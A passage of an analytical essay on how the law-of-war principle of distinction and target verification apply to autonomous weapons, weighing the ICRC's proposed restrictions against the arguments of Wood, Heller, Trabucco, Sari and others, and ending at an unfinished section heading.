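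### The case for restricting weapons to objects that are military by nature

The ICRC wants states to agree a treaty that would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. It argues that the person who activates the weapon must ensure that whatever triggers a strike, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, will be a military objective at that moment. If each engagement counts as an attack, this duty follows fairly directly from Article 48, although "ensure" is a strict word in a body of law that elsewhere requires people to do what is feasible.

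Since nobody chooses the particular object after activation, the argument continues, the user can meet the duty only if whatever matches the profile is likely to keep the same legal status until the strike. This is persuasive for a munition that circles for hours, but weaker for one that is active for ninety seconds over a hotel a commander is watching, because the troops inside could hardly leave in that time. The ICRC also recommends limits on duration and area, so it could accept this point and reply that a treaty needs a rule for the ordinary case.

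The ICRC then argues that the status of objects that are military by location, purpose or use can change quickly and depends on signs no general profile can include. The example of the baker's lorry strongly supports this. Other cases support it less, since a bridge that carries the enemy's only supply railway might remain a military objective for months. But a general profile for "railway bridges" would also match bridges that carry only commuters, and a commander who wants to hit one particular bridge can simply send a missile to its coordinates.

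Finally, the ICRC argues that objects that are military by nature are different, because their contribution to military action varies less and people can more easily tell them from civilian objects. It lists weapons, military radars, tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships. Its example is a weapon that reacts to an enemy submarine's sonar signature, shape and direction of travel, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger. The evidence for this is good at sea and in the air. On land it depends on the type of vehicle, because few civilian vehicles resemble a tank but many resemble an army lorry.

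The ICRC claims only that such targets carry a lower risk. It says that nobody may classify whole categories of objects as military objectives in advance, "except to some extent" where they are military by nature. The words "to some extent" are necessary because even an object on the ICRC's list can stop being a lawful target.

A profile based on shape will match a tank in an open-air museum, just as it matches a tank on a plinth, although neither contributes to military action. Some lawyers might say that the museum tank is no longer military by nature, and others that it is but fails the rest of the definition of a military objective. Either way, attacking it is unlawful. The designer could also require a hot engine or movement, but the weapon would then miss tanks that are parked and cold. A planner could instead mark the museum on the map as a place the weapon must not strike. However,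 the status of a displayed tank can change. In June 2014, separatists in Kostiantynivka, in eastern Ukraine, started up a Second World War tank that stood on a memorial and drove it off its pedestal.

An abandoned radar is a harder case, because the right answer isn't obvious even to someone who knows all the facts. If the crew has fled and the enemy is likely to come back for the radar, destroying it may well bring a definite advantage, and armies often destroy abandoned equipment for this reason. If the front has moved eighty kilometres and nobody can recover the radar, the advantage has probably gone. A weapon that homes on emissions would ignore a silent radar in both cases, so it would sometimes pass over a lawful target, which is a fairly harmless mistake. A former military radar that civilian air traffic controllers have taken over and switched back on is more dangerous, because it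 still emits like a military one.

A warship looks the same after a ceasefire as before, and it is still enemy, armed and military by nature. Lawyers could argue about whether sinking it would still offer a military advantage, since fighting may resume, but the attack would break the ceasefire either way. No sensor reading from the ship would reveal the ceasefire, so a more detailed target profile would not help. Someone has to be able to recall the weapon, or it has to switch itself off after a set time. In 1907, states addressed a similar problem by agreeing that unanchored contact mines at sea must become harmless within an hour of the user losing control of them.

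The by-nature restriction therefore removes most of the difficulty of determining an object's status. It works best when the weapon is active briefly, in a place people have already checked for museums, captured equipment and anything else that looks military but isn't.

### Oil and other "war-sustaining" objects

Lawyers disagree about the test for oil, whereas for the lorry and the radar they mostly agree on the test but struggle to find the facts. Article 52(2) requires a contribution to "military action". The United States reads this more widely than most states do, and its Military Commissions Act of 2009 refers instead to an opposing force's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability".

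The difference is small for some oil facilities and large for others. An army's own fuel depot is a military objective on either reading. Most lawyers would also accept a refinery that supplies a substantial share of an army's diesel, if destroying it offered a definite advantage. But suppose a terminal exports crude oil and the country's army uses none of it. The terminal contributes only money, which the government may spend on ammunition or on schools. On the American view, it can be a lawful target because its revenue sustains the war, but the more common view is that the link between the oil and any military action is too remote.

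American lawyers often cite the Civil War, in which Union forces destroyed Confederate cotton because the South sold it to pay for arms. A more recent precedent is the campaign against Islamic State's oil trade. In November 2015 American aircraft destroyed 116 tanker trucks in eastern Syria, after dropping leaflets that warned the drivers to run. Other governments in the coalition also bombed oil facilities. Opponents reply that the treaty's wording is "military action", not "war effort", and that almost any business that pays tax helps sustain a war, so the wider category has no obvious limit.

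The wording favours opponents of the US view that revenue alone can make a target lawful. State practice supports that view more than the wording does, but it is ambiguous. Islamic State also ran its own vehicles on the oil, so a government could join the bombing for that reason without accepting the US view.

Political disagreement about military objectives is older than their present definition. In *The Birth and Life of the Definition of Military Objectives*, Benvenisti recounts that German delegates at a conference in Brussels in 1874 argued that the goal of war was to crush the enemy and "rob him of the means of resistance". He traces the present definition to a resolution that an association of international lawyers adopted in Edinburgh in 1969. Its author was Friedrich August von der Heydte, a West German law professor who had joined the Nazi party in 1933 and commanded troops in the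 Wehrmacht.

Benvenisti argues that Heydte wanted to favor regular armies, which could afford discriminating weapons, and to make lawbreakers of guerrillas, who could not. In the 1970s, states of the Non-Aligned Movement took over his definition of "military objective" and turned it into a constraint on regular armies. This history makes it implausible that the term was ever a neutral description that engineers could copy into a machine, although the motives of a rule's drafters don't settle what it means now.

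Recognising an oil facility is easier than deciding whether it is a lawful target. A refinery has tall columns, rows of round storage tanks and usually a flame, and a classifier could probably find one as reliably as it finds a battle tank. If two allies shared a target profile for oil export terminals, the weapon would perform identically for both, yet one government might regard the strikes as lawful and the other as attacks on civilian objects.

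If autonomous weapons could select only objects that are military by nature, they would not have to resolve this dispute, since an oil terminal isn't inherently military on any ordinary reading. States would still have to agree on which objects are military by nature. *Bombs, Bots* lists ammunition depots and bunkers alongside tanks and jets as objects to recognise, and a government that wanted to use autonomous weapons freely would have a reason to keep adding buildings to the list.

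### Whether critics apply the wrong standard

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood, a researcher in military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, first argues that the critics he answers define autonomous weapons broadly but criticise only a few of them. The broad definition covers homing torpedoes, missile defences and anti-radiation missiles. Most autonomous weapons now in use or development target equipment, and for many of them, telling military targets from civilian ones is never difficult. Military aircraft fly faster than airliners and carry electronic identification, and no one could reasonably mistake a civilian ship for a warship.

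Wood mainly argues that distinction imposes duties on people and governs their attacks. A rifle or a hand grenade can't distinguish anything, and the law doesn't require it to. A very large bomb isn't unlawful merely because someone could drop it on a town. Similarly, he contends that an autonomous weapon that often confuses civilian and military objects has fewer lawful uses than a more accurate one, but may still have some. The commander must know what the weapon does well and badly, and which civilian objects in the area of use might match its target profile. Wood accepts that Article 51(4) bans weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective, but he denies that autonomous weapons as a class fit that description.

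Wood adds that the law permits an attack that the attacker expects to harm civilians if the target is military, the attacker minimises the harm, and the harm isn't excessive in relation to the military advantage. In his view, a commander who knows that the anti-tank weapon might strike civilian construction machines may therefore still release it if destroying the tanks is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the risk to civilians doesn't outweigh the advantage.

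Wood answers the objection that a bomb kills civilians because they are near the target, whereas an autonomous weapon mistakenly selects them as targets. In his example of the drone that attacks a command centre and mistakes mops for rifles, he finds no breach of the law when the commander releases the drone, because the commander directed it at a military objective. If a poor ability to tell civilians from soldiers were enough for a breach, the bomb would be worse, since it has no such ability. Wood also finds no breach when the drone fires by mistake, because the drone isn't an agent and the commander's intention is the same as if he had dropped the bomb. Any breach has to lie in the commander's choice between the two weapons, and he chose the one he expected to kill fewer civilians.

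This reply works well against the claim that no machine could ever satisfy distinction, but less well against the ICRC, which also separates weapons that are indiscriminate by nature from indiscriminate attacks with lawful weapons. Wood doesn't discuss the ICRC's proposal to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, and most of his examples of easily recognized targets would meet that restriction.

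The ICRC and Wood disagree more about opaque weapons. The ICRC holds that using a weapon amounts to firing blind if users can't understand, predict or explain what it will do. It thinks weapons whose behaviour machine learning can change after activation are especially likely to fail this test. Wood asks only whether the weapon is predictable enough for the mission. His standard seems right for a weapon whose error rate has been measured in similar conditions, even if nobody can explain each error. It is less reassuring when the conditions are new, because a commander has no good basis for judging how predictable the weapon will be.

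Wood and the ICRC disagree more sharply about the construction machines. Wood would weigh the danger to them against the value of the tanks. On the ICRC's view, if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, the attack is indiscriminate regardless of the tanks' value.

Whether Wood or the ICRC is right depends partly on what counts as a "specific military objective". Wood's command centre is one building at a known address, and the drone stays there, so we can naturally say that the commander attacked the building and that the civilian deaths were incidental. A munition that searches twenty square kilometres for tanks is not sent to a known address. The commander can say that he directed it at the enemy's armour, but if it hits an excavator two kilometres from the nearest tank, the excavator is not collateral damage in the usual sense, because there was no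 military objective at that spot. The ICRC maintains that each engagement is a separate attack, in which case this one struck only a civilian object. Wood's reasoning suggests that the release was a single attack on all the armour in the area, which would make the excavator an incidental loss.

The Protocol doesn't specify which way to count. Suppose the commander knows that four excavators are working in the area and that the weapon sometimes mistakes them for tanks. The ICRC's reading would require him to wait until they had gone or use something else, while Wood's would allow him to release the weapon if the tanks mattered enough and he had no better way to destroy them.

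## What distinction requires when the target is a person

A person can be a lawful target without threatening anyone, like the enemy soldier asleep in barracks, and can also threaten others without being a lawful target. A shopkeeper who points a rifle at looters during a war may be about to kill someone, but he is still a civilian and no army may target him. There are four combinations:

| | Lawful target | Not a lawful target |
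|---|---|---|
| Threatens someone now | A soldier firing at the enemy; a civilian sniper fighting for the other side | A shopkeeper aiming at looters; bank robbers shooting at police |
| Threatens nobody now | A sleeping soldier; an army cook | A baker; a soldier who has surrendered |

Melzer's 2009 guidance for the ICRC, *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, gives a gunfight between robbers and police as an example of violence that occurs during a war but is not part of it. Police may still shoot the robbers to save lives, but under the rules of law enforcement, which generally allow lethal force only as a last resort.

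A weapon that attacked every immediate threat and nothing else would therefore pass over some lawful targets, which breaks no rule, but it would also kill the shopkeeper, which would be unlawful. A designer could add conditions to protect him, but only if a machine can detect how he differs from a sniper.

### Combatant status

In a war between states, combatants are the members of the armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains. Almost everyone else is a civilian. One rare exception is people who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader. The enemy may attack combatants because of their status, whatever they are doing, so an army cook is as much a lawful target as a machine-gunner.

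This seems to suit a machine well. Heller, an international lawyer in Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that an attacker need only recognise a uniform, or the fixed sign that militia members must wear, to target such people lawfully, without knowing what they intend. He cites a Chinese company's program that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with almost 95 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do. However, such photographs usually show a clean garment in good light, whereas a soldier's jacket may be muddy, half hidden by a hedge and seen from above.

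Even a system that recognizes clothing perfectly must still infer the wearer's status. A camera can detect the pattern of a jacket, but not whether its wearer is still in the army. Membership of regular forces ends when someone leaves active duty and returns to civilian life, so a veteran digging his garden in his old army jacket is a civilian. A medic may wear the same uniform as the riflemen beside him, with only an armband to distinguish him.

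Private contractors make distinction harder. In March 2009 the American command responsible for Iraq and Afghanistan had nearly 243,000 civilians under contract, 12 per cent of them in security work, according to Schmitt in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. A contractor with body armour and a rifle outside a base looks much like a soldier. Enemy troops may attack him if he is defending the base against them, because that is direct participation in hostilities, but not if he is there to keep out thieves. Melzer concedes that these two jobs can be hard to tell apart.

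Lawyers also disagree about how much force an attacker may use against a combatant. Heller writes that the law permits any amount. Melzer argues that the attacker may use only the force needed for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances, which might rule out killing a lone sleeping soldier whom a patrol could easily capture. Schmitt, a military lawyer who took part in the discussions behind the guidance, reports that this recommendation drew perhaps the fiercest criticism of all. Because a flying warhead can't take prisoners, it has a further disadvantage if Melzer is right.

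### Direct participation in hostilities

Civilians lose their protection from attack if they participate directly in hostilities, and only for as long as they do so. No treaty defines direct participation. Between 2003 and 2008, the ICRC brought together 40 to 50 legal experts at a time to clarify it, but they disagreed so strongly that the ICRC published the resulting guidance as its own view. Several experts, including Schmitt, withdrew their names. The guidance isn't binding. It sets three conditions, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation, and even Schmitt says they reflect the experts' broad understanding.

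The *threshold of harm* requires that the act be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects. Military harm need not be large or violent. Melzer's examples include clearing the enemy's mines, tapping the high command's telephones, and guarding captured soldiers so that their own side can't free them. The experts also discussed a woman who repeatedly peeked into a building where troops had taken cover, to show the attackers where the troops were. Refusing to be an informant doesn't meet the threshold, nor does cutting off a town's water if this has no military effect.

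A drone could observe shots, or someone removing mines from a road. It could also observe the woman at the window, but she might be looking for her son. It probably could not observe a telephone tap. Because the condition concerns likely harm, somebody also has to predict what the act will lead to.

*Direct causation* requires that the act cause the harm in "one causal step", or be an integral part of a specific operation that does. In Melzer's example, a lorry driver who takes ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly participating directly, but one who takes it from a factory to a port isn't. Both lorries are military objectives, but anyone who attacks the second must count the driver as a civilian when weighing the expected harm. Making weapons and financing a war are also indirect on this view, so the financier of an armed group keeps his protection.

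A drone can observe which way a lorry is heading and how far it is from the front, but it usually has to infer what the lorry is carrying and what someone will do with the cargo next. Roadside bombs are an even harder case, because planting one is direct participation, but the experts could not agree on whether building one in a workshop is too.

Schmitt thinks "one causal step" is too strict, and says nobody at the meetings proposed it. In his example, a civilian reports troop movements to an intelligence centre, which analyses the report and passes it to planners, who wait for a good moment to attack. He thinks the civilian has surely participated directly, despite the several steps. Melzer might well agree, since he counts sending tactical intelligence to attacking forces as an integral part of an operation. Their difference is therefore probably smaller than it looks. On either view,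 a drone can't determine from watching a man talk on a telephone how closely his call is connected to an attack.

*Belligerent nexus* requires that the act be designed to support one side in the war by harming the other. The bank robbers don't meet this condition, and refugees who block a road that an army urgently needs don't either. Civilians who block the same road to help insurgents retreat would meet it, though from the air they could look identical to the refugees.

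In the ICRC's example of the weapons thief, only this condition separates stealing for money from stealing for the enemy, because both thefts directly deprive the army of weapons. The best evidence of the thief's purpose would be where he delivers the weapons, but by then he may no longer be participating. If he sells them to insurgents purely for profit, even lawyers who knew all the facts might disagree about whether he was participating.

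Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines can't apply these rules because they can't read intentions. Heller replies that this exaggerates the role of intentions. The guidance supports him, since Melzer distinguishes there between the objective purpose of an act and the state of mind of the person doing it. A child who fires at troops, or a man who does so under duress, can lose protection just as a willing fighter does. Heller argues that acts such as shooting at soldiers or marking targets for an attack are enough by themselves for a person to lose protection.

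This reply works for most shooting, but a purpose can be objective and still be impossible to see, as the two thefts show. Even shooting at soldiers isn't always direct participation. If the looters at the shop are soldiers and the owner fires to stop them from robbing and killing his family, he is defending himself against a crime, not fighting for the other side.

Heller also discusses a hypothetical case from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. He thinks a machine would recognise an obvious toy at least as well as the soldier, and might understand the mother better if she shouted "toy" in a language the soldier didn't speak. But Heller accepts that the soldier would be better at seeing that the children are playing if the guns look real and the mother doesn't shout anything that clear.

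A civilian who participates directly in hostilities loses protection only during the act, which includes preparing for it, travelling to the place and returning. A farmer who plants a bomb at night therefore regains his protection when he gets home, although a court can still punish him. A weapon that had stored his image that night could correctly identify him the next afternoon and kill him while he was protected.

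### Members of armed groups

Rebels often have no uniforms, and many live among civilians. Melzer proposes that a person belongs to an organised armed group, for targeting purposes, only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. Government forces may then attack him at any time until he gives up that role. The definition covers commanders, as well as recruits whom the group has trained and equipped to fight but who haven't yet done so. It doesn't cover recruiters, trainers, propagandists or people who smuggle or repair weapons, unless they also fight.

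A fighter may reveal his role by wearing a uniform or carrying certain weapons. Otherwise, Melzer would infer it from behaviour, such as repeatedly taking part in fighting in circumstances that suggest a permanent role. A machine might recognise the same man's face in three battles, but it would still have to infer whether he belongs to the armed group or is a villager who joins in whenever the fighting reaches his street.

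Schmitt objects that this is unfair to regular armies. An army's cook is a lawful target at any time, while an armed group's cook is a target only while he takes part in the fighting. Schmitt also finds the test impractical, because a commander who recognises a man from an earlier battle usually can't know whether the man fights regularly or fought only once. Schmitt would let the enemy attack every member of the group's armed wing for as long as he belongs to it. He points out that membership is sometimes certain, such as when soldiers have captured a membership list. When it isn't, he adds, the law already requires attackers to presume that the person is a civilian.

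The comparison between the cooks is a strong objection, since it is hard to see why the army's cook deserves less protection. But Melzer's worry is also reasonable, because ties to an armed group can come from clan or family, and a loose membership test might expose a fighter's cousins to attack.

Schmitt's test would be easier to automate where a group's members wear a badge or live in a remote camp, because a machine wouldn't have to work out what each person does. It would also make more people targets, including members who don't fight, such as cooks. Where the members wear no badge and live in an ordinary town, membership is as hard to see as what each person does.

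### Surrender and incapacity

The law protects combatants who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have been captured, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or are too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. A weapon that selects people by their uniforms is especially dangerous to them, since they are still wearing theirs.

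In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the actions that indicate surrender vary between countries and between kinds of military unit, and that two armies may have different conventions in mind. He concludes that recognising surrender basically means recognising an intention, and that a machine would also have to distinguish real surrenders from feigned ones.

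Sparrow asks only that a machine do as well as we could reasonably expect of a human soldier. He also accepts that an army might ethically use a weapon that can't recognise surrender if there is very little time between launch and impact, since the target then has little chance to surrender. His objection is therefore much stronger against a munition that searches for hours than against one that strikes within seconds.

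According to the ICRC, some states, including Belgium and France, interpret a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, interpret it only as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC also describes a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands, and another about to shoulder his weapon and attack. Their movements might look similar to a sensor.

Heller answers Sparrow by pointing to the word "clearly" in the legal test for surrender. A soldier who wants to give up remains a target until he shows it, and once he raises his hands he is protected even if his opponents suspect a trick. The standard commentary on Additional Protocol I lists a few recognised signs, such as putting down one's arms and raising one's hands, or emerging from shelter with a white flag. An aircraft's crew should waggle the wings and, if possible, open the cockpit. Heller therefore considers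 identifying surrender another recognition task, involving only a few signs.

Heller thinks feigned surrender is no special problem for machines either. Soldiers usually can't detect it, he argues, or their enemies would have stopped trying it long ago. A reliable sign of a trick is that the man reaches for the weapon he has just put down, and a machine could notice this too.

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller make a similar reply to a 2021 article by Steven Umbrello and Nathan Wood, which argued that machines can't reliably tell when someone is out of the fight because this depends on context. By 2023 Wood, who wrote *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, had said that existing systems can recognise raised hands as a sign of surrender.

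Heller is right about the legal test, and recognising the usual signs of surrender may be enough when a soldier is standing in the open with his hands up. But recognising those signs doesn't help with the wounded, because the law doesn't require an unconscious soldier to signal anything. Umbrello and Wood's argument covered incapacity as well as surrender, but Trabucco and Heller's reply deals only with surrender. Suppose a thermal camera shows a soldier lying still in a ditch. He is a lawful target if he is asleep or aiming a rifle, but not if he has passed out from loss of blood, and the camera would show much the same warm shape in all three cases.

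People can also surrender only if they know that a weapon is about to attack them and that it will notice their signal. Ukraine has published instructions for Russian soldiers who want to surrender to its drones, and some have followed a drone into captivity while an operator watched the video. A munition with no operator could at best turn away. A commander might have reason not to want this feature, because the soldier could pick up his rifle again once the munition had gone.

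The laws of war forbid denial of quarter, which means conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that a swarm of autonomous weapons that can't recognise surrender or incapacity might break this rule, because its user could expect it to strike many people already out of the fight.

### Whether posing a threat makes killing permissible

A person is *liable* to be killed if killing him would not wrong him. Philosophers disagree about whether posing a threat is enough to make someone liable, and this question is separate from what the law permits.

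Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), argues that soldiers on both sides lose their right not to be attacked because they have become dangerous to each other. He holds the political leaders who started the war responsible for whether it is just. He counts even a sleeping soldier as dangerous, because the soldier is part of a force that will fight again. He also thinks that workers who make weapons may be attacked while in the factory, but that those who produce the army's food may not, because soldiers would need to eat even in peacetime.

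Robert Fullinwider gave a narrower account in *War and Innocence* (1975), based on self-defence. If Smith is shooting at Jones, Jones may kill Smith to save himself, even if gangsters have forced Smith to shoot by threatening his family. The gangsters standing nearby are guiltier than Smith, which matters in deciding whom to punish, but self-defence doesn't permit Jones to kill them because it depends on who is posing the threat.

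Jeff McMahan rejects both accounts in *Killing in War* (2009). A bank robber can't claim self-defence when he shoots a guard who is aiming at him, because the guard's threat is justified. McMahan argues that people are liable to attack if they are morally responsible for an *unjust* threat. Soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion are therefore not liable, however dangerous they are to the invaders. The invaders usually are liable, though they may be less responsible if someone deceived or coerced them. People who threaten nobody directly can also be responsible, such as businessmen who persuade their government to start an unjust war.

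McMahan doesn't want to write this into the law of war. Almost every army believes its cause is just, so a rule that allowed only the just side to kill would restrain hardly anyone. He accepts that, for practical reasons, the law should treat both sides alike.

Fullinwider's account best fits a machine that detects only threats, because what matters is that Smith is shooting, which a sensor can often observe. But self-defence and the defence of others require a person to defend, so they wouldn't justify an uncrewed drone in killing a man who fires at it unless he was also threatening people. On Walzer's account, the machine would be more restrained than morality requires, since it would spare sleeping soldiers.

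On McMahan's account, a machine that selects targets by factual threat criteria would be detecting the wrong thing. Both sides could buy it, and it would kill a defender as readily as an invader. This doesn't favor human riflemen in general, because they also rarely refuse to fight for an unjust cause, and the people who send the machine could decide whether their cause is just before releasing it. But the invaders may include both a volunteer and a terrified boy whose commander has threatened to shoot him. A soldier sometimes notices the difference and holds his fire, which a machine that detects only two raised rifles can't do. McMahan's view therefore gives some support to keeping a person in the decision.

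### A ban, or a comparison with soldiers

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Its main argument, which it also makes about objects, is that users can't judge every possible strike in advance if a target's status can change. A soldier can become protected within seconds, and nobody can list all the signs that he is protected. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations.

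The argument is stronger for people than for objects. Any soldier can be wounded or surrender, so no class of people is as stable a category of target as objects that are military by nature.

The ICRC also relies on precedents. The 1997 mine-ban treaty prohibits mines designed for a person to set off, but not anti-vehicle mines. Other treaties prohibit lasers designed to blind people and bullets that explode in the human body, but armies have still developed lasers and explosive weapons for use against equipment. The ICRC wants states to agree on a ban early, because the prohibition of blinding lasers worked partly by coming before any army had them in service.

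The comparison with mines is imperfect because a mine explodes under anyone who steps on it, whereas a weapon that recognised uniforms and surrender would be much more selective. The more often that recognition fails, the more the precedent applies. The ban would also not cover a weapon that targets tanks, which is not anti-personnel in the ICRC's sense, even if it kills a crew who are climbing out to surrender.

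Trabucco and Heller doubt that a ban would work, because the states most active in developing these weapons oppose one. They exaggerate when they claim that almost every state that had made, traded or used anti-personnel mines either refused to join the mine treaty or rejected a categorical ban. Britain, France and Italy had all made such mines and did join. But several states bordering Russia began to leave the treaty in 2025, which supports Trabucco and Heller's broader doubt about whether such bans last when governments feel threatened.

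Their main argument is that a ban might cost lives. They say critics usually compare the machine with the rules, but should compare it with soldiers. They cite a study that attributed nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan to misidentification. (This presumably refers to casualties caused by American and allied forces, since insurgents killed most of the civilians.) Soldiers also mistake their own side for the enemy. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 24 per cent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 tanks and armoured vehicles that American forces lost.

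In one incident in Afghanistan, American soldiers mistook a group of people cutting grass for armed men. The enemy had attacked in the area before, and the soldiers expected another attack. They took the group for men because they saw no headscarves, which the women and girls were using to carry the grass, and they mistook the group's metal sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one of the group and wounded four, all aged between six and seventeen.

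Trabucco and Heller link these errors to psychological research. Stress, heat and lack of sleep impair attention, and people under threat tend to act without checking the consequences. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think that someone else was holding one. A machine doesn't tire, and it has no life to protect by shooting early. Being armed would not make it more likely to classify the grass-cutters as armed, although training it mainly on pictures of fighters might.

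Their evidence about soldiers is much better than their evidence about machines. They mention a security system that detects weapons with nearly 95 per cent accuracy, but it does so as people walk through a doorway or turnstile, which is much easier than spotting a rifle on a hillside. They concede that current systems would struggle with recognition in dense cities, and that machine judgement still lags behind people's. They call their comparison impressionistic and propose testing both machines and soldiers on each mental task a soldier has to perform, such as telling a sickle from a rifle.

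The ICRC and its critics are partly answering different questions. Trabucco and Heller ask whether a machine would make fewer mistakes than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. The ICRC asks whether a commander can know, before releasing the machine, that it will strike only lawful targets. A machine could do better than the soldier and still fail the ICRC's test. But a well-measured low error rate would give the commander a good idea of what to expect, so research of the kind Trabucco and Heller propose could weaken the case for a complete ban. Until someone does that research, the claim that machines would protect civilians better is a plausible prediction and a weak basis for releasing weapons against people.

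Trabucco and Heller suggest, as a precaution, letting a weapon target only categories of people who are unquestionably lawful targets, for example people wearing enemy uniforms and firing at friendly troops in a place with no civilians. This would exclude the shopkeeper, the thief and the grass-cutters, and also most of the soldiers an army may lawfully attack. The weapon would still need to detect when a soldier it was allowed to target had stopped firing because he was badly wounded.

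## Who makes the legal judgement once the weapon is released

A commander can decide in the morning that enemy howitzers are lawful targets, but someone or something must still establish before the strike that the tracked vehicle a munition finds at noon is an enemy howitzer. Once the munition is searching alone, usually only the munition can do this.

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it must take every feasible step to confirm that their target is a military objective and that no other rule of the Protocol protects it. This duty is called target verification. Sari's paper is mainly an attempt to work out who performs it when a machine picks the target.

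### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four parts. Suppose an air force suspects that the enemy is running a headquarters from a farmhouse:

- *Gathering information.* Analysts collect drone video of the farmhouse and intercept radio messages from it.
- *Assessing reliability.* They ask whether the video is recent enough and whether the enemy might have sent the messages to mislead them.
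- *Legal characterisation.* A commander, with a lawyer's advice, concludes that a farmhouse the enemy uses in this way meets the definition of a military objective.
- *Individuation.* The pilot confirms that the building in the sights is that farmhouse, and not the similar one across the road.

The treaty expressly mentions only legal characterisation. Sari infers the rest from the word "verify", the drafting history and national military manuals. This seems reasonable, since verifying a target requires evidence about that particular target.

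The duty concerns the particular thing under attack. In Sari's example, knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military by nature doesn't establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry. He supports this with judgments of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. When the tribunal tried Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges required more than an assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about specific targets and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, the appeal judges refused to accept that the general character of the zones hit made the attacks lawful. Neither case involved a weapon that selected its own targets, but both make it harder to argue that approving a category and an area is enough.

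The law requires attackers to try to verify that their targets are military, but it does not require them to succeed. In the 1970s the ICRC proposed two draft wordings, one of which would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military. The British delegation objected that such an absolute obligation was unrealistic, and states agreed to require what is feasible, meaning practically possible given humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker who checks carefully and is still wrong has therefore not necessarily broken this rule, although how much doubt he may accept is disputed.

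Verification also has to continue until the attack. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it has moved elsewhere. Under the Norwegian manual, attackers who lose sight of a person they intend to kill must identify him again. In NATO's procedure, headquarters staff may validate a target weeks before a strike, but only as a file. Positive identification just before the attack connects the file to a real object, and Sari concludes that the duty to verify is complete only then.

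The British manual places the duty on anyone who has any discretion over how an attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. This test gives an odd result for an autonomous weapon, because nobody is exercising discretion at the moment when someone would normally choose between two vehicles.

### Two ways of dividing the work

Sari applies his four parts to the Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, and to an imagined system based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. The real SPICE-250 uses deep learning to recognise types of target through its camera. In standard use the pilot assigns each bomb a particular target before release, so the bomb isn't an autonomous weapon. In Sari's imagined system, the user instead sends the bomb to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose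 positions nobody knows.

This is only a modest extrapolation. Rafael has let customers set their own policies on whether the bomb may attack something else when it can't find its assigned target, and has mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade.

| Part of verification | Harpy | System modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of radar signals; the weapon detects emissions | People prepare the target profiles; the weapon searches with its camera |
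| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be; the weapon checks each emission | People set how close a match must be; the weapon checks each object |
| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Individuation | The weapon | The weapon, which may also have to rank and track several objects |

The division looks almost the same in both cases, but Sari argues that the imagined system does considerably more than the Harpy. The Harpy confirms its target by the feature that defines the category, a hostile radar's emission. It strikes as soon as it confirms the match, so it doesn't have to track one object among several. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

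Sari's account of the Harpy is slightly too generous. A waveform can identify a type of radar but not its operator, so a former military radar in civilian hands would still match. The Harpy strikes immediately after a match, but it can search for two and a half hours first, so the commander's judgement about the area may be out of date by then. The emission is still very good evidence of a military target in most places, because few civilians operate air-defence radars.

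The imagined system relies on proxy features, which are measurable and stand in for the property that legally matters. Its camera detects a combination of shapes that resembles the howitzers in its training images, and nobody may know exactly which shapes it uses. It can't detect that a vehicle is an enemy howitzer contributing to military action. Sari notes that the weapon's reliability therefore depends on how well the proxy features correspond to the legal property.

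A weapon can be very good at detecting a proxy and noticeably worse at finding lawful targets. Suppose that 98 of every 100 objects it selects have a howitzer's barrel, turret and tracks, but only 90 per cent of objects with those features in the search area are working enemy howitzers. The rest are wrecks, museum pieces or guns captured by friendly troops. If the two objects without the features are also unlawful or pointless to attack, about 88 of the 100 selections are correct (0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.88). Perfect detection of the features would raise this only to 90. To do better, the user would have to find a better proxy or choose an area with fewer misleading objects.

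The imagined system also takes time to hit an object after choosing it. If a howitzer drives behind a barn and a combine harvester emerges, the weapon must detect that it is now following something else. When it finds several matching objects, it has to rank them, and Article 57(3) may then apply. If attacking any of several military objectives would bring a similar advantage, this rule requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. A weapon that ranks howitzers only by the quality of the match would not take the danger to civilians into account.

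Rafael says the SPICE-250 learns a target's characteristics before the strike. Sari writes that if a system could adjust its own target profiles or thresholds, it would be hard to tell whether the system was applying the legal category people had given it or making a new one. A weapon that stops learning before release at least applies the same rule throughout the mission, even if nobody can read it.

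### The Patriot and the Tornado

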